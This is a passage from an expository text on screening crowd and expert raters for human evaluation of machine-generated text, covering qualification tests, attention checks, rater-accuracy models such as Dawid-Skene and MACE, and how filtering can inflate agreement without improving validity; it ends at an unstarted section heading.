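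A test may also measure a different skill than the study needs. Krishna's applicants had to tell a real continuation from an unrelated passage, but in the main task they chose between two machine-written continuations, neither of which was the right answer. Passing the test showed that they could follow a text, which the main task requires, but not that they could judge style. On criteria such as coherence, the gold answers are partly the researchers' own opinions, so a test also favors applicants who share them.

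### How the pool of applicants determines the panel

A pass mark does not determine how good the panel will be, because that also depends on who applies. Suppose the ten-question test is open to two pools of applicants, one mostly careful and one mostly not:

| Chance of a right answer | Careful pool, applicants | Careful pool, those who pass | Poor pool, applicants | Poor pool, those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
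| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 1% | 60% | 12% |
| 75% | 30% | 22% | 30% | 56% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% | 10% | 33% |

If the team draws three people from those who passed, the chance that at least one is a guesser is about 2% with the careful pool and 31% with the poor one. A paper that reports only "all raters passed a qualification test with a score of at least 80%" could have used either pool. The pass rate among applicants is more informative, because it is 72% in the careful pool and 28% in the poor one.

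Doubling the test to 20 questions, with 16 correct answers needed to pass, reduces guessers to 2% of those who pass from the poor pool, but people who are right 75% of the time still make up 56% of them. To get a better panel, the team would have to raise the pass mark or recruit elsewhere, as Krishna's team did by looking for teachers and writers.

### Attention checks

A qualification test measures what raters can do when they know their answers count, while attention checks hidden among the real items test whether they keep reading. In *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) showed raters news articles that began with human-written sentences and continued with text from GROVER, a 2019 language model. The raters had to identify where the generated text began. In one example out of ten, the text told them to select "human-written" at every step. About a quarter of the crowd workers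 failed this check, and removing them cut the data from 3,244 judgments to 1,848.

An explicit instruction detects only raters who skip the text, but other checks can target more specific faults. In *UniSumEval*, raters looked for factual errors in summaries and could see a language model's verdict on each sentence. To find raters who just copied the verdict, Lee and colleagues replaced 20% of the tasks with checks that had preset answers. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) altered outputs so that they deserved a low score on a particular criterion. To pass this check, a rater has to read the output and understand the criterion.

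The team must also decide how many failures to allow. Suppose a careful rater sees 20 checks and misses 2% of checks by accident. If the team excludes people after one failure, this rater has a 33% chance of being excluded. If it excludes them after three, the chance falls below 1%, and a person who misses half the checks is still almost certain to be excluded. Spiliopoulou and colleagues removed raters who failed repeatedly and had others redo their work. In *RoFT*, most workers judged ten examples and so saw about one check each. With one check, someone who reads only half the time has an even chance of passing.

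### Trial periods and reading times

Zhang and colleagues offered the 26 workers who passed their qualification test a trial of ten tasks, about an hour of work in all. In each task, the worker read an article and scored four summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they captured its main points. Nineteen workers started the trial and 12 finished it.

The only requirement was to finish, so the trial selected workers for endurance, not for correct scores. It also had to be long enough to measure agreement, because with fewer than eight completed tasks per worker, the confidence interval for the workers' kappa included zero, and their agreement could not be distinguished from chance. All 12 workers who finished the trial accepted the main job of 30 tasks, and eight completed it within a week. The process began with 200 workers and had cost $514 by the end of the trial.

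One of the 12 finishers submitted most of the trial tasks in less time than it would take to read the articles at 130 words a minute. This person had answered at least 17 of the 18 test questions correctly. The case supports the old objection that people can take a qualification test carefully and then hurry through the paid work. They can also have someone else take the test, or ask a language model for the answers.

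Reading time can reveal such behavior, but the limit is hard to set. At 130 words a minute, a 400-word article takes just over three minutes. Adults usually read English silently at well over 200 words a minute, and at 240 they would finish in 1 minute 40 seconds, so a three-minute minimum would exclude many honest readers. In the invented study, a rater who has already read an article to score A's summary needs much less time for B's. Raters can also evade a time limit by leaving the page open while they do something else. It is safer to treat a short time as a reason to look at the rater's other work.

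### Repeated and damaged items

Direct Assessment, a method for evaluating machine translation, mixes checks on the raters into the translations they score. Raters score each translation from 0 to 100. In the original design, one task contains 100 translations. Seventy are system outputs, ten are damaged copies of some of those outputs, ten are exact repeats of others, and ten are translations by people. At least 40 other translations separate each damaged copy or repeat from the matching output, so that raters are unlikely to remember their first score.

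The damage depends on the question. If raters judge meaning, a program deletes a run of words, such as four words from a translation of 9 to 15 words. If they judge fluency, it copies two words into another part of the sentence. The team then assesses each rater separately:

1. For every damaged pair, subtract the damaged copy's score from the original's.
2. For every repeated pair, calculate the difference between the first and second scores.
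3. Use a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the order of the values instead of their size, to check whether damage changed the scores more than repetition did.
4. Keep all of the rater's work if the p-value is below 0.05. Otherwise, discard all of it.

Damaged copies are needed as well as repeats because a rater who gives everything a 70 would score the repeats consistently. The comparison allows for normal variation in a rater's scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and it doesn't penalize raters for being strict or lenient. It doesn't require a gold answer, since the original only has to be better than its damaged copy.

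About 5% of people who score at random will pass, because that is the error rate of the significance test. The check can also exclude careful raters who score few pairs. If damage lowers a rater's scores by an average of one standard deviation of the differences, the rater has about a two-thirds chance of passing with ten pairs of each kind and about a 98% chance with 30.

The share that passes varies widely. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), 131 workers made 13,214 judgments, almost exactly half of which came from workers who passed. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), only about 20% of workers passed, whether they read the translations or listened to them. A low pass rate could mean that many workers were careless, that the damage was hard to notice, or that each worker saw too few pairs.

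Other researchers have adapted the idea. *QAScore* (2022) damaged machine-written questions by replacing a short piece of each with other text. In *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025), each file of 44 items included a good translation, a bad one and a repeat of each. Separate tests checked whether raters were consistent and whether they could tell good from bad. *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024) used wrong translations to give raters live feedback. Raters saw an emoji that depended on how many of these translations they had scored above 34 out of 100, so they had a chance to improve.

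Testing raters with damaged items does not reveal a bias that happens to favor the undamaged text. A rater who rewards length will pass by giving a lower score to a translation with four words missing, but only because it is shorter. Damage is also easier to notice than the differences between the outputs of good systems. A rater may notice a missing phrase every time and still be unable to say which of two fluent summaries is more coherent.

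### Exclusion for disagreeing with the others

A team without gold answers or damaged items can compare each rater with the rest of the panel. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) used two main raters for each of four Indian languages and checked them on 20 samples against the average of five people's scores. The share of scores within one point of that average, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 76% to 93%. This measure is lenient, because a person who always answered 4 would score 100% if all the averages lay between 3 and 5.

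Some teams also drop the raters who agree least with the others. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, object that this raises agreement even if the excluded raters were good, and that the rule has no natural stopping point. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, note that people who often differ from the majority are not necessarily less accurate, because they may apply different criteria. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that filtering out suspected spammers can distort the distribution of labels.

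With three raters, a majority is only two people. Suppose Ana and Ben both reward length, while Cleo scores coherence as the instructions ask. A rule that removes the rater who agrees least with the others will remove Cleo, the only one who followed the instructions.

### The Dawid-Skene model

A statistical model can estimate each rater's accuracy and weight their answers accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to combine conflicting entries in patient records when nobody knew the true answer.

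For yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a summary contains a factual error, the model's unknowns are the share of summaries that are faulty, whether each summary is faulty, and two rates for each rater. The first rate is how often the rater calls a faulty summary faulty, and the second is how often the rater calls a sound summary faulty. The model assumes that raters make errors independently of one another, given a summary's true state.

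The difficulty is circular, since the team needs the right answers to measure the raters and good raters to find the right answers. The EM algorithm solves this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with a provisional answer for every summary, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these answers as correct and calculate the share of faulty summaries and each rater's two rates.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each summary is faulty.
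4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each summary as partly faulty and partly sound according to its probability, until the figures stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example of step 3. Applied to summaries, it would look like this. Suppose 20% of summaries are faulty and the raters have these rates:

| | Calls a faulty summary faulty | Calls a sound summary faulty | Answer for this summary |
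|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | faulty |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | faulty |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | sound |

If the summary is faulty, the chance of these answers is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by 0.2, the share of faulty summaries, gives 0.00975. If the summary is sound, the chance is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by 0.8, the share of sound summaries, gives 0.0768. The probability that the summary is faulty is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three raters called it faulty. The probability is low partly because faulty summaries are rare. If half of all summaries were faulty, it would be 34%, and the summary would still more likely be sound.

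The model handles some bad raters better than exclusion does. If a rater's answers are unrelated to the truth, their two rates are equal, so their vote cancels out of the calculation. A rater who is too strict but consistent still provides information, and the model corrects for the strictness. Even raters who were always wrong would be useful, as long as there were not too many of them.

### Why three raters cannot test the model

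Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the number of quantities the data provide. With *R* raters, there are two rates for each rater plus the share of faulty items, or 2*R* + 1 unknowns. The raters can give 2ᴿ combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations must add up to 1, so the data provide 2ᴿ − 1 independent quantities.

| Raters | Unknowns | Observed quantities | Left over for testing the model |
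|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | too few to estimate it |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 | 20 |

Two raters are too few for the model unless the team already knows some of the values. Three are just enough to estimate everything, but not to check the assumption that the raters' errors are independent. Rating more items doesn't help, because it makes the same seven quantities more precise without adding new ones.

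In Walter and Irwig's main example, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it, and that the first and third radiologists missed 24% and 25% of cases, while the second missed 36%. The second radiologist also had the highest false alarm rate, at 3.5% compared with about 1% for each of the others.

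Walter and Irwig point out that there are other explanations besides the obvious one, that the second reader was less accurate. This reader may have used different criteria, or the first and third readers may have tended to make the same mistakes, which would produce the same data. The seven estimates reproduce the observed counts almost exactly, so the fit can't be used to tell which explanation is right. A fourth reader would have provided some evidence.

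The estimates are also imprecise. The standard errors for the rates of missed cases were between 11 and 17 percentage points, because fewer than 100 of the 1,692 men had the condition. A study of a good summarizer may have only six faulty outputs in 100, which is too few to estimate how often each of three raters misses a fault.

### MACE

The MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) model of Hovy and colleagues describes raters more simply. On each item, a rater either gives the correct label or ignores the item and picks a label out of habit. The rater's trust score is the probability that they do not ignore the item. Suppose a rater has a trust score of 0.8 and answers "sound" 90% of the time when ignoring the item. The probability that this rater answers "sound" is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, for a faulty summary and 0.8 + 0.18, or 98%, for a sound one.

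The software estimates the trust scores, habits and correct labels with the same kind of alternating procedure as the Dawid-Skene model. It runs 50 rounds from each of 100 random starting points and keeps the best fit. A second version also assumes that most people either try or don't, with few in between. If the team has gold answers for some items, it can enter them, and the software uses those items only to adjust the trust scores.

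MACE has fewer unknowns than the Dawid-Skene model when there are many possible answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, MACE has five for each rater and Dawid-Skene has 20. For yes-or-no judgments, both have two per rater, but MACE has one fewer overall because it assumes that all labels are equally common. With a panel of three, MACE has six unknowns and seven observed quantities, which leaves one quantity to test the model's fit. However, a poor fit could simply mean that sound summaries outnumber faulty ones.

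Hovy's team compared the trust scores with raters' true accuracy on three sets of language tasks, with 34 to 164 crowd workers each. Scores from the better version of MACE had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for each rater's average agreement with the others. Those tasks had right answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Questions about coherence may not have a right answer, and MACE would then give a low trust score to a careful reader with unusual taste. Like plain kappa, MACE also does not account for the order of ratings on a scale.

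### Screening before the scores and excluding people afterwards

Researchers screen raters by platform records, qualification tests and trial periods before the main ratings are collected, so nobody can choose these rules to obtain a particular result. The rules can still produce a poor or one-sided panel, but every item gets its planned number of raters.

Excluding people later can leave gaps. Zhang and colleagues gave the main job of 30 tasks to 276 workers who had not gone through their tests, with 20 workers per task, and then filtered them by their MACE trust scores:

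| Minimum trust score | Workers kept | Tasks with at least one rater left | Average raters per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 30 of 30 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 27 of 30 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 8% | 18 of 30 | 1.2 |

The larger risk is that the team has already seen the results. Attention checks and damaged items carry less of this risk, even when the team removes raters at the end, because the team judges raters by their answers on control items rather than by the scores under study. But this protection depends on fixing the rules in advance. A team that can decide afterwards whether to apply each of four rules can choose from up to 16 panels, and more if it can also adjust the thresholds.

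When a team screens raters by comparing them with each other or by fitting a model such as MACE, it relies on the same scores it uses to decide which system is better. In the earlier example, B's lead was 0.5 points for Ana, 0.3 for Ben and −0.2 for Cleo. If the team drops Cleo, the only rater who preferred A, for disagreeing with the other two, B's average lead rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

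## What screening does to agreement, and why higher agreement can mislead

Screening can raise an agreement coefficient several times over. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used tests to cut 200 Mechanical Turk workers to 12. The researchers measured agreement at each stage, compared the final panel with workers who had not taken the tests, and checked some of the scores against experts' scores.

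### Agreement at each stage of the tests

The 200 workers took the qualification test in four rounds of 50, and alpha averaged 0.25 across the rounds. It rose to 0.41 when the team left out the 62 workers who had failed the attention check.

Carelessness is enough to explain this rise. If the 31% who failed had answered without regard to the texts, only pairs of workers who both passed would have agreed beyond chance. These are about 48% of all pairs, so alpha would have been about 0.48 × 0.41, or 0.20. The actual alpha was 0.25, so the workers who failed did not answer entirely at random. Part of the rise may also come from the check itself. Workers passed by selecting the answers they were told to select, so if the calculation includes those answers, everyone who passed agrees on them.

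The 12 workers who finished the trial had an alpha of 0.396 over the 40 summaries, or 0.454 without the one who answered too fast to have read the articles. The four who had made no mistakes on the qualification test reached 0.443, and the eight who had made one mistake reached 0.358. With only 40 summaries, the gap between these two groups is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence for a stricter pass mark.

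Three researchers from outside the project did the same trial and reached an alpha of only 0.201. Zhang and colleagues present this result as a success for their tests, because the crowd workers agreed with each other more than these experts did. With three researchers and 40 summaries, the gap could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it doesn't show that the crowd workers are better judges of which points in an article matter.

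### Screened and unscreened workers on the same task

For the main job, raters compared short summaries without reading the articles. Each of the 30 tasks showed a reference summary and four machine-written ones. Raters gave each machine summary two scores from 1 to 5, one for how much of its information was in the reference and one for how much of the reference's information it included, for a total of eight scores per task and 240 in all. The machine summaries came from models available by 2023, and some had glaring faults, such as describing a woman as "found guilty of killing herself".

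The team compared the eight screened workers who finished the job with the 276 who had not taken the tests. It also hired eight people through CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers find reliable online workers.

| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 276 unscreened workers | 0.080 |
| The same, slow enough and with at least three tasks done (25 workers) | almost unchanged |
| The same, as medians of five workers | 0.188 |
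| The same, with a MACE trust score of at least 0.5 | 0.380 |
| The same, with a MACE trust score of at least 0.6 | 0.472 |
| The same, with a MACE trust score of at least 0.7 | 0.754 |
| Eight CloudResearch workers | 0.513 |
| Eight screened workers | 0.534 |

The "unscreened" workers had still met the platform requirements, which alone clearly did not produce a panel that agreed.

The time filter kept only workers who spent longer on the texts than it takes to read them at 130 words a minute. It made almost no difference, perhaps because each text was only a sentence or two long, so even a careless worker could easily exceed the minimum time.

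The team calculated the grouped medians by randomly dividing each task's 20 workers into four groups of five and treating each group's median as the score of one new rater. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of five such workers should have reached about 0.30. The medians may have fallen short because they discard some information or because the workers' errors were not independent. By the same formula, the average of about 13 unscreened workers would be as reliable as one screened worker.

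The highest alpha in the table, 0.754, is the least trustworthy. At a minimum trust score of 0.7, MACE left raters on only 18 of the 30 tasks, with an average of 1.2 raters per task. If that average refers to the 18 tasks, at most four of them had more than one rater, and the alpha comes only from those tasks.

The rise in alpha is also partly circular, because MACE selects workers whose scores agree with each other and alpha then measures that agreement. Most workers did only one or two tasks, so some would have agreed by chance.

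Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost of the main job at $27 per worker for the screened panel, $31 for CloudResearch and $175 for MACE with a minimum score of 0.5. MACE is expensive because the team paid 20 workers for each task and discarded most of their scores. The $27 can't include recruitment, since the tests cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 people who qualified. Adding the full $514 to this job would raise the cost to about $91 for each of the eight screened workers, still roughly half the MACE figure, and the team could use the same people again.

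### What else differed between the two groups

The difference between 0.080 and 0.534 is too large to be a sampling accident, but it isn't a measurement of what the tests did. The screened workers differed from the others in several ways:

- **Training.** They had completed the training that came before the qualification test.
- **Practice.** They had scored 40 summaries in the trial, and then did 30 tasks in the main job. The others did about two tasks each.
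- **Persistence.** The panel consists of people who chose to finish both the trial and the main job.
- **Pay.** The published costs work out to about $0.90 per task for the screened workers and $0.70 for the others, including the platform's fees, so their pay may have differed.

The number of raters also affects agreement. Someone who gives 240 scores has more time to settle on what a 3 means than someone who gives 16. Eight people can also score unusually alike by chance. Within the screened panel, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.68 across pairs, so a different eight might have produced a noticeably different alpha.

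The CloudResearch workers had not taken the team's training, test or trial, but they agreed almost as well as the screened panel, so high agreement on this task didn't depend on those particular tests. It could have come from CloudResearch's own vetting, or from each panel having the same eight people rate everything. To separate these causes, a team would have to assign applicants at random to take the tests or skip them, and then have the same number of people from each group complete all the tasks.

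An experiment on hate speech shows how much instructions alone can do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, all of whom judged the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
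| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, screening can't explain the difference. Detailed guidelines raised kappa by about 0.6, more than the gap in alpha between Zhang's screened and unscreened workers. Guidelines may have less effect on ratings of text quality, where it is harder to write a rule for every case. But when a study both trains and tests its raters, we can't attribute the result to the test.

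### A small test after a lot of training

*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem more clearly. Raters scored 300 explanations, such as why a claim is false or why a post is hateful, from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. People had written the explanations, but the rating procedure is the same as for machine-written text.

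The team first tried Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. Their alpha was 0.139. The team judged the results unreliable and hired graduate students from its own institute. Three students rated each explanation, and their alpha was 0.721.

The students attended training sessions with examples of low, moderate and high quality. They then took a test in which they rated five explanations on two criteria and had to choose the right level for at least nine of the ten ratings. Two of the eight candidates failed and got more training and a second attempt, which one of them also failed.

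The test therefore excluded only one of the eight candidates, which is unlikely to account for much of the rise from 0.139 to 0.721. Most of the rise must come from the training and from who the students were. The test could also have helped by making candidates take the training seriously or by showing the team who needed more of it, but that is different from filtering out bad raters.

Working conditions probably mattered too. The students worked for researchers at their own institute, who paid them by the hour and advised them to spend about a minute on each explanation, or longer on hard ones. They averaged two minutes. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so workers who read slowly earn less per hour. Huang and colleagues describe the crowd trial only briefly and don't say how many workers or ratings the 0.139 is based on, so its precision is hard to judge.

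The study also doesn't show that the students' scores were more correct, because the team used those scores as the ground truth. The gold answers for the test came from experienced Mechanical Turk workers, although three experts had verified them. Students who had learned the team's idea of a "moderate" explanation would agree with each other even if other readers didn't share it.

### Whether the screened workers gave better scores

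Zhang and colleagues checked their raters against experts. On 50 of the 240 questions, chosen at random, they compared the median score from each group of workers with the median score from a group of experts. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items.

The correlation with the experts was 0.03 for the screened workers (95% interval −0.61 to 0.65), 0.10 for workers selected by MACE, and 0.08 for CloudResearch workers, and the last two intervals were about as wide as the first. The team acknowledges that it can't conclude from these figures how well crowd workers match experts, and that its tests do not guarantee correct scores. People who cite the study for its high agreement seldom mention this result.

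All three groups in the comparison had gone through some form of selection, so even precise correlations would not have shown whether selection improved the scores.

There is a further problem with the published numbers. The intervals are as wide as 10 questions would produce. With 50 questions, a correlation of 0.03 should have an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31. The paper's appendix lists the medians for all 50 questions, and recalculating the correlations from that list gives different values:

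| Group | Published correlation with experts | Recalculated from the listed medians |
|---|---|---|
| Screened workers | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| CloudResearch workers | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Workers selected by MACE | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The recalculated correlation of 0.33 has an interval of about 0.05 to 0.55. The screened workers' scores were probably related to the experts', but only weakly, and their lead over the other two groups could easily be due to chance. The estimate also depends heavily on three questions for which the screened workers' median was 5 and the experts' was 1 or 2. Without them, the correlation is 0.52, but dropping them would be hard to justify because the only reason to single them out is that the workers and experts disagreed.

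In one of the three, the reference summary is about a chief executive who rarely speaks to the press, and the machine summary says only that "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight". The experts gave it a 1, because none of its information is in the reference. The screened workers and the CloudResearch workers both had a median of 5, the score for a summary whose information is all in the reference. In another question, the two texts announce the birth of two red panda cubs in sentences that differ by one preposition. The experts gave a 5 and the screened workers a 2.

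People who had passed a strict reading test seem unlikely to have made these mistakes. The team may have matched some scores to the wrong questions. That would weaken the correlation with the experts but leave agreement within each group high. This is only a guess, but if it is right, we can learn little about the workers from the correctness result.

The experts are also an imperfect standard, since their alpha was 0.52, slightly below the screened workers' 0.534. But their median scores were not mostly noise, because they had a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-4's scores.

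### Two groups that agree internally but not with each other

In the listed medians, the screened workers and the CloudResearch workers correlated at 0.54 with each other, higher than either group did with the experts. Two groups recruited in different ways can therefore agree with each other and still differ from the experts, whose judgment the study treats as correct.

The workers selected by MACE are a more extreme case. Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with the screened workers' scores, task by task:

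| Minimum trust score | Average correlation among the MACE workers | Average correlation between MACE workers and screened workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | −0.23 |

As the threshold rises, the MACE workers agree more with one another, but their agreement with the screened workers doesn't improve. Two other ways of calculating the correlation between the groups also gave negative values. The team also averaged the tasks' correlations ignoring their signs, and got about 0.3. Two sets of eight unrelated scores would also average about 0.3 by this method, so the result isn't evidence of a relationship.

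Both groups answered the same questions about the same texts, so they can't both have been right. The listed medians suggest that MACE favored workers who rarely gave low scores. The MACE workers' median was below 3 for only 1 of the 50 questions, compared with 13 for the experts and 12 for the screened workers. If most of the crowd carelessly gave a 3, 4 or 5, the model would treat those scores as correct and rate anyone who gave a bad summary a 1 as less reliable.

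These results also complicate the simplest explanation for the unscreened workers' low alpha, which is that some of them rated like the screened workers and the rest gave noise. Their alpha of 0.080 is about what you would expect if 39% of the ratings came from the first group. But then a filter that worked should have found many of that group, and the workers it kept should have given scores similar to the screened panel's. They did not, so either MACE could not identify those people from a couple of tasks each, or there were few of them.

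### How selection can raise agreement without improving the scores

Agreement can also rise when every rater is careful. Suppose each item is a pair of summaries, one more fluent and the other more accurate, shown in random order. In a large pool of raters, 60% always choose the more fluent summary and 40% always choose the more accurate one.

If 60% of raters prefer fluency and 40% prefer accuracy, two raters drawn at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Because the texts appear in random order, two raters who ignored them would agree half the time, so the expected kappa is 0.04. The accurate text gets 40% of the votes.

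Now the researchers add a qualification test whose gold answers reward accuracy. It passes 10% of those who prefer fluency and 90% of those who prefer accuracy:

1. Those who prefer fluency and pass make up 0.6 × 0.1, or 6% of the pool.
2. Those who prefer accuracy and pass make up 0.4 × 0.9, or 36% of the pool.
3. The panel therefore comes from 42% of the pool, and 36/42 of them, or 86%, prefer accuracy.
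4. Two of them agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%.

The table also shows the opposite test, which passes 90% of those who prefer fluency and 10% of those who prefer accuracy.

| | Pairwise agreement | Expected kappa | Votes for the accurate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 52% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Test that rewards accuracy | 76% | 0.51 | 86% |
| Test that rewards fluency | 87% | 0.74 | 7% |

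The first test raises kappa from 0.04 to 0.51, similar to the rise in alpha from 0.080 to 0.534 in Zhang's study, although no rater in this example is careless. The second test raises kappa further and leads to the opposite verdict. A team that chose the test that produced higher agreement would choose the one that rewards fluency, only because more raters in the pool already preferred fluent text.

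The researchers could explain the first result by saying that the test removed people who didn't check the facts and were taken in by smooth writing. A critic could say that the researchers valued accuracy, rejected most people who did not, and then reported that the remaining raters agreed. Which description is right depends on whether the raters were asked to pick the more accurate summary or the better one. If they were asked about accuracy, those who chose by fluency gave wrong answers, and the test improved the panel's validity. But if they were asked which summary was better, they answered honestly, and the test replaced the public's preference with the researchers' own.

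Zhang's tests probably screened out some workers for carelessness and others for judging the articles differently. The attention check did not depend on taste. The other questions covered matters of fact, such as whether a summary contains information missing from the article, but also coherence and how well the summary captured the main points. On the last two, a worker who differed from the authors twice lost a place in the trial, whatever the reason for the difference.

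### What the excluded raters can reveal

Suppose instead that the 60% have no preference and choose at random because they do not read the texts. Again, 10% of them pass the same test, as do 90% of those who prefer accuracy. A team can look at the people it excluded for evidence of which description fits.

| | 60% prefer fluency | 60% choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the test | 52% | 58% |
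| Agreement after the test | 76% | 87% |
| Agreement among excluded raters | 87% | 50% |
| Votes for the accurate text before the test | 40% | 70% |
| Votes for the accurate text after the test | 86% | 93% |

Screening raises agreement whether the excluded raters shared a preference or weren't reading. A team can tell which by measuring how often the excluded raters agree with one another. Raters with a shared preference agree more often than the selected panel does, while raters who weren't reading agree no more often than chance. To check this, the team has to let at least some of the people who fail the screening do the real task, and most studies turn them away.

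High agreement among excluded raters doesn't prove that they were careful, because careless raters can share a habit such as always clicking the left-hand text. To check for this habit, the team can repeat some pairs with the order reversed. Raters who always click left will then choose the other text, but those who prefer fluency will choose the same one again.

Such habits seem common. *Balancing Quality and Variation* examined two data sets that still included the people their creators had identified as spammers. In one, the spammers were 19 of the 123 people who labelled 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In the other, they were 40 of the 207 Mechanical Turk workers who answered a survey about their work. Most spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers were less random than those of honest raters.

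This is a serious problem for any rule that drops the raters who agree least with the others. When opinions vary, someone who always gives the most common answer will agree with the others fairly well and pass the filter, while a careful person with a minority opinion may not. The paper ranked raters by their average kappa with the others, by MACE and by a third method, CrowdTruth, and removed the lowest-ranked ones step by step. In the survey, no method ever classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. In the safety data, kappa and MACE did better than that assumption only while they removed fewer than 10% of raters. With every method, removing more people eventually moved the average labels away from those of the honest raters.

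The paper recommends removing fewer than 5% of raters by such methods. MACE removed 81% of Zhang's unscreened workers at the mildest threshold and 92% at the strictest. The 5% limit may be too cautious for a paid rating task in which most people are careless, since at least four in five people in both data sets were honest, and neither data set concerns text quality. The data sets' creators also relied on judgment to identify the spammers. But the warning about minority opinions applies to any criterion on which careful readers differ.

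Some teams use agreement to choose whose judgment will count most. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with writing expertise scored texts by language models. Two people scored each text, and kappa was 0.71. Before releasing the data, the researchers asked the five people who had agreed most with the others to recheck every score. These five were probably attentive and may have caught many slips. But their taste was also closest to the group's, so their recheck could remove unusual but defensible scores along with the mistakes.

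### Disagreement as information

A growing group of researchers argues that disagreement among raters is often worth keeping. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, which concerns labelled data in general, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual practice confuses two meanings of "bias". A rater whose scores are far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but is not necessarily prejudiced or incompetent. A rater who belongs to the community that a text is about may know more than the rest of the panel, in which case the average is wrong.

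They also argue that people disagree about more than matters of taste. People disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Some of this disagreement comes from the question itself. In an experiment they cite, people were less likely to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule forbids. Raters who are told only to score "quality" have to guess what the scores are for, and different guesses can lead to different scores.

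If that is right, a low coefficient can be a useful sign that the instructions are vague, or that a system serves some readers well and others badly. An average over a screened panel hides the second possibility. In the worked example, a developer who saw the 86% would not learn that most of the original raters preferred the other text.

Careless raters also disagree, which is the weak point of this position. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that approaches like theirs will have limited use unless researchers find ways to maintain quality without discarding disagreement. They suggest control questions on which no reasonable person could differ, checks of whether raters agree with their own earlier answers, and several rounds of qualification tasks, for which they cite the study by Zhang and colleagues as an example.

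That example fits only partly. A qualification test doesn't compare applicants with each other, so it doesn't exclude people merely for being in the minority. But Zhang's test compared them with the authors, partly on subjective criteria. Such a test can remove minority opinions as thoroughly as a filter based on agreement, and does so before anyone has recorded them. It would serve Fleisig and colleagues' purpose if every question had only one defensible answer.

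Röttger and colleagues say a team should decide how much disagreement to accept by choosing in advance between two aims. If the team wants raters to apply one standard, set out in the guidelines, disagreement means that somebody made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. If it wants to survey what people think, disagreement is part of the result, and a low kappa shows at most that the question is subjective. Röttger and colleagues criticize data sets that follow neither aim, because the labels represent neither a clear standard nor a range of opinion.

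Many evaluations of generated text don't make clear whether raters should apply a set standard or give their own preferences. A form that asks for "coherence from 1 to 5" sets no clear standard, but evaluators average the scores as if it did. For consistency with a source article, a set standard makes sense, and so does a demanding screening test, since the article settles most questions. For overall preference, it is more natural to measure raters' own views, and the test should check only whether they read the texts and understood the question. Coherence lies somewhere in between. A team can legitimately apply its own standard of coherence, but it should publish that standard and describe the result as a judgment by that standard, not as what readers prefer.

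Pursuing agreement can also affect the systems that researchers build. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, warn that an unchecked effort to reduce disagreement could reward text that is further from natural human language. Readers respond differently to wit, ambiguity or an unusual structure, and they agree more easily about plain text. If a team keeps only the criteria and raters that produce high agreement, and then develops its system to raise the resulting scores, the system may learn to avoid anything that divides readers.

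Reporting correlation alongside agreement, as Amidei and colleagues later proposed, doesn't guard against this, because screening raters can raise both. As Zhang's team raised the MACE threshold, the correlation among the remaining workers rose along with alpha.

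## Whether screening changes the conclusions about systems

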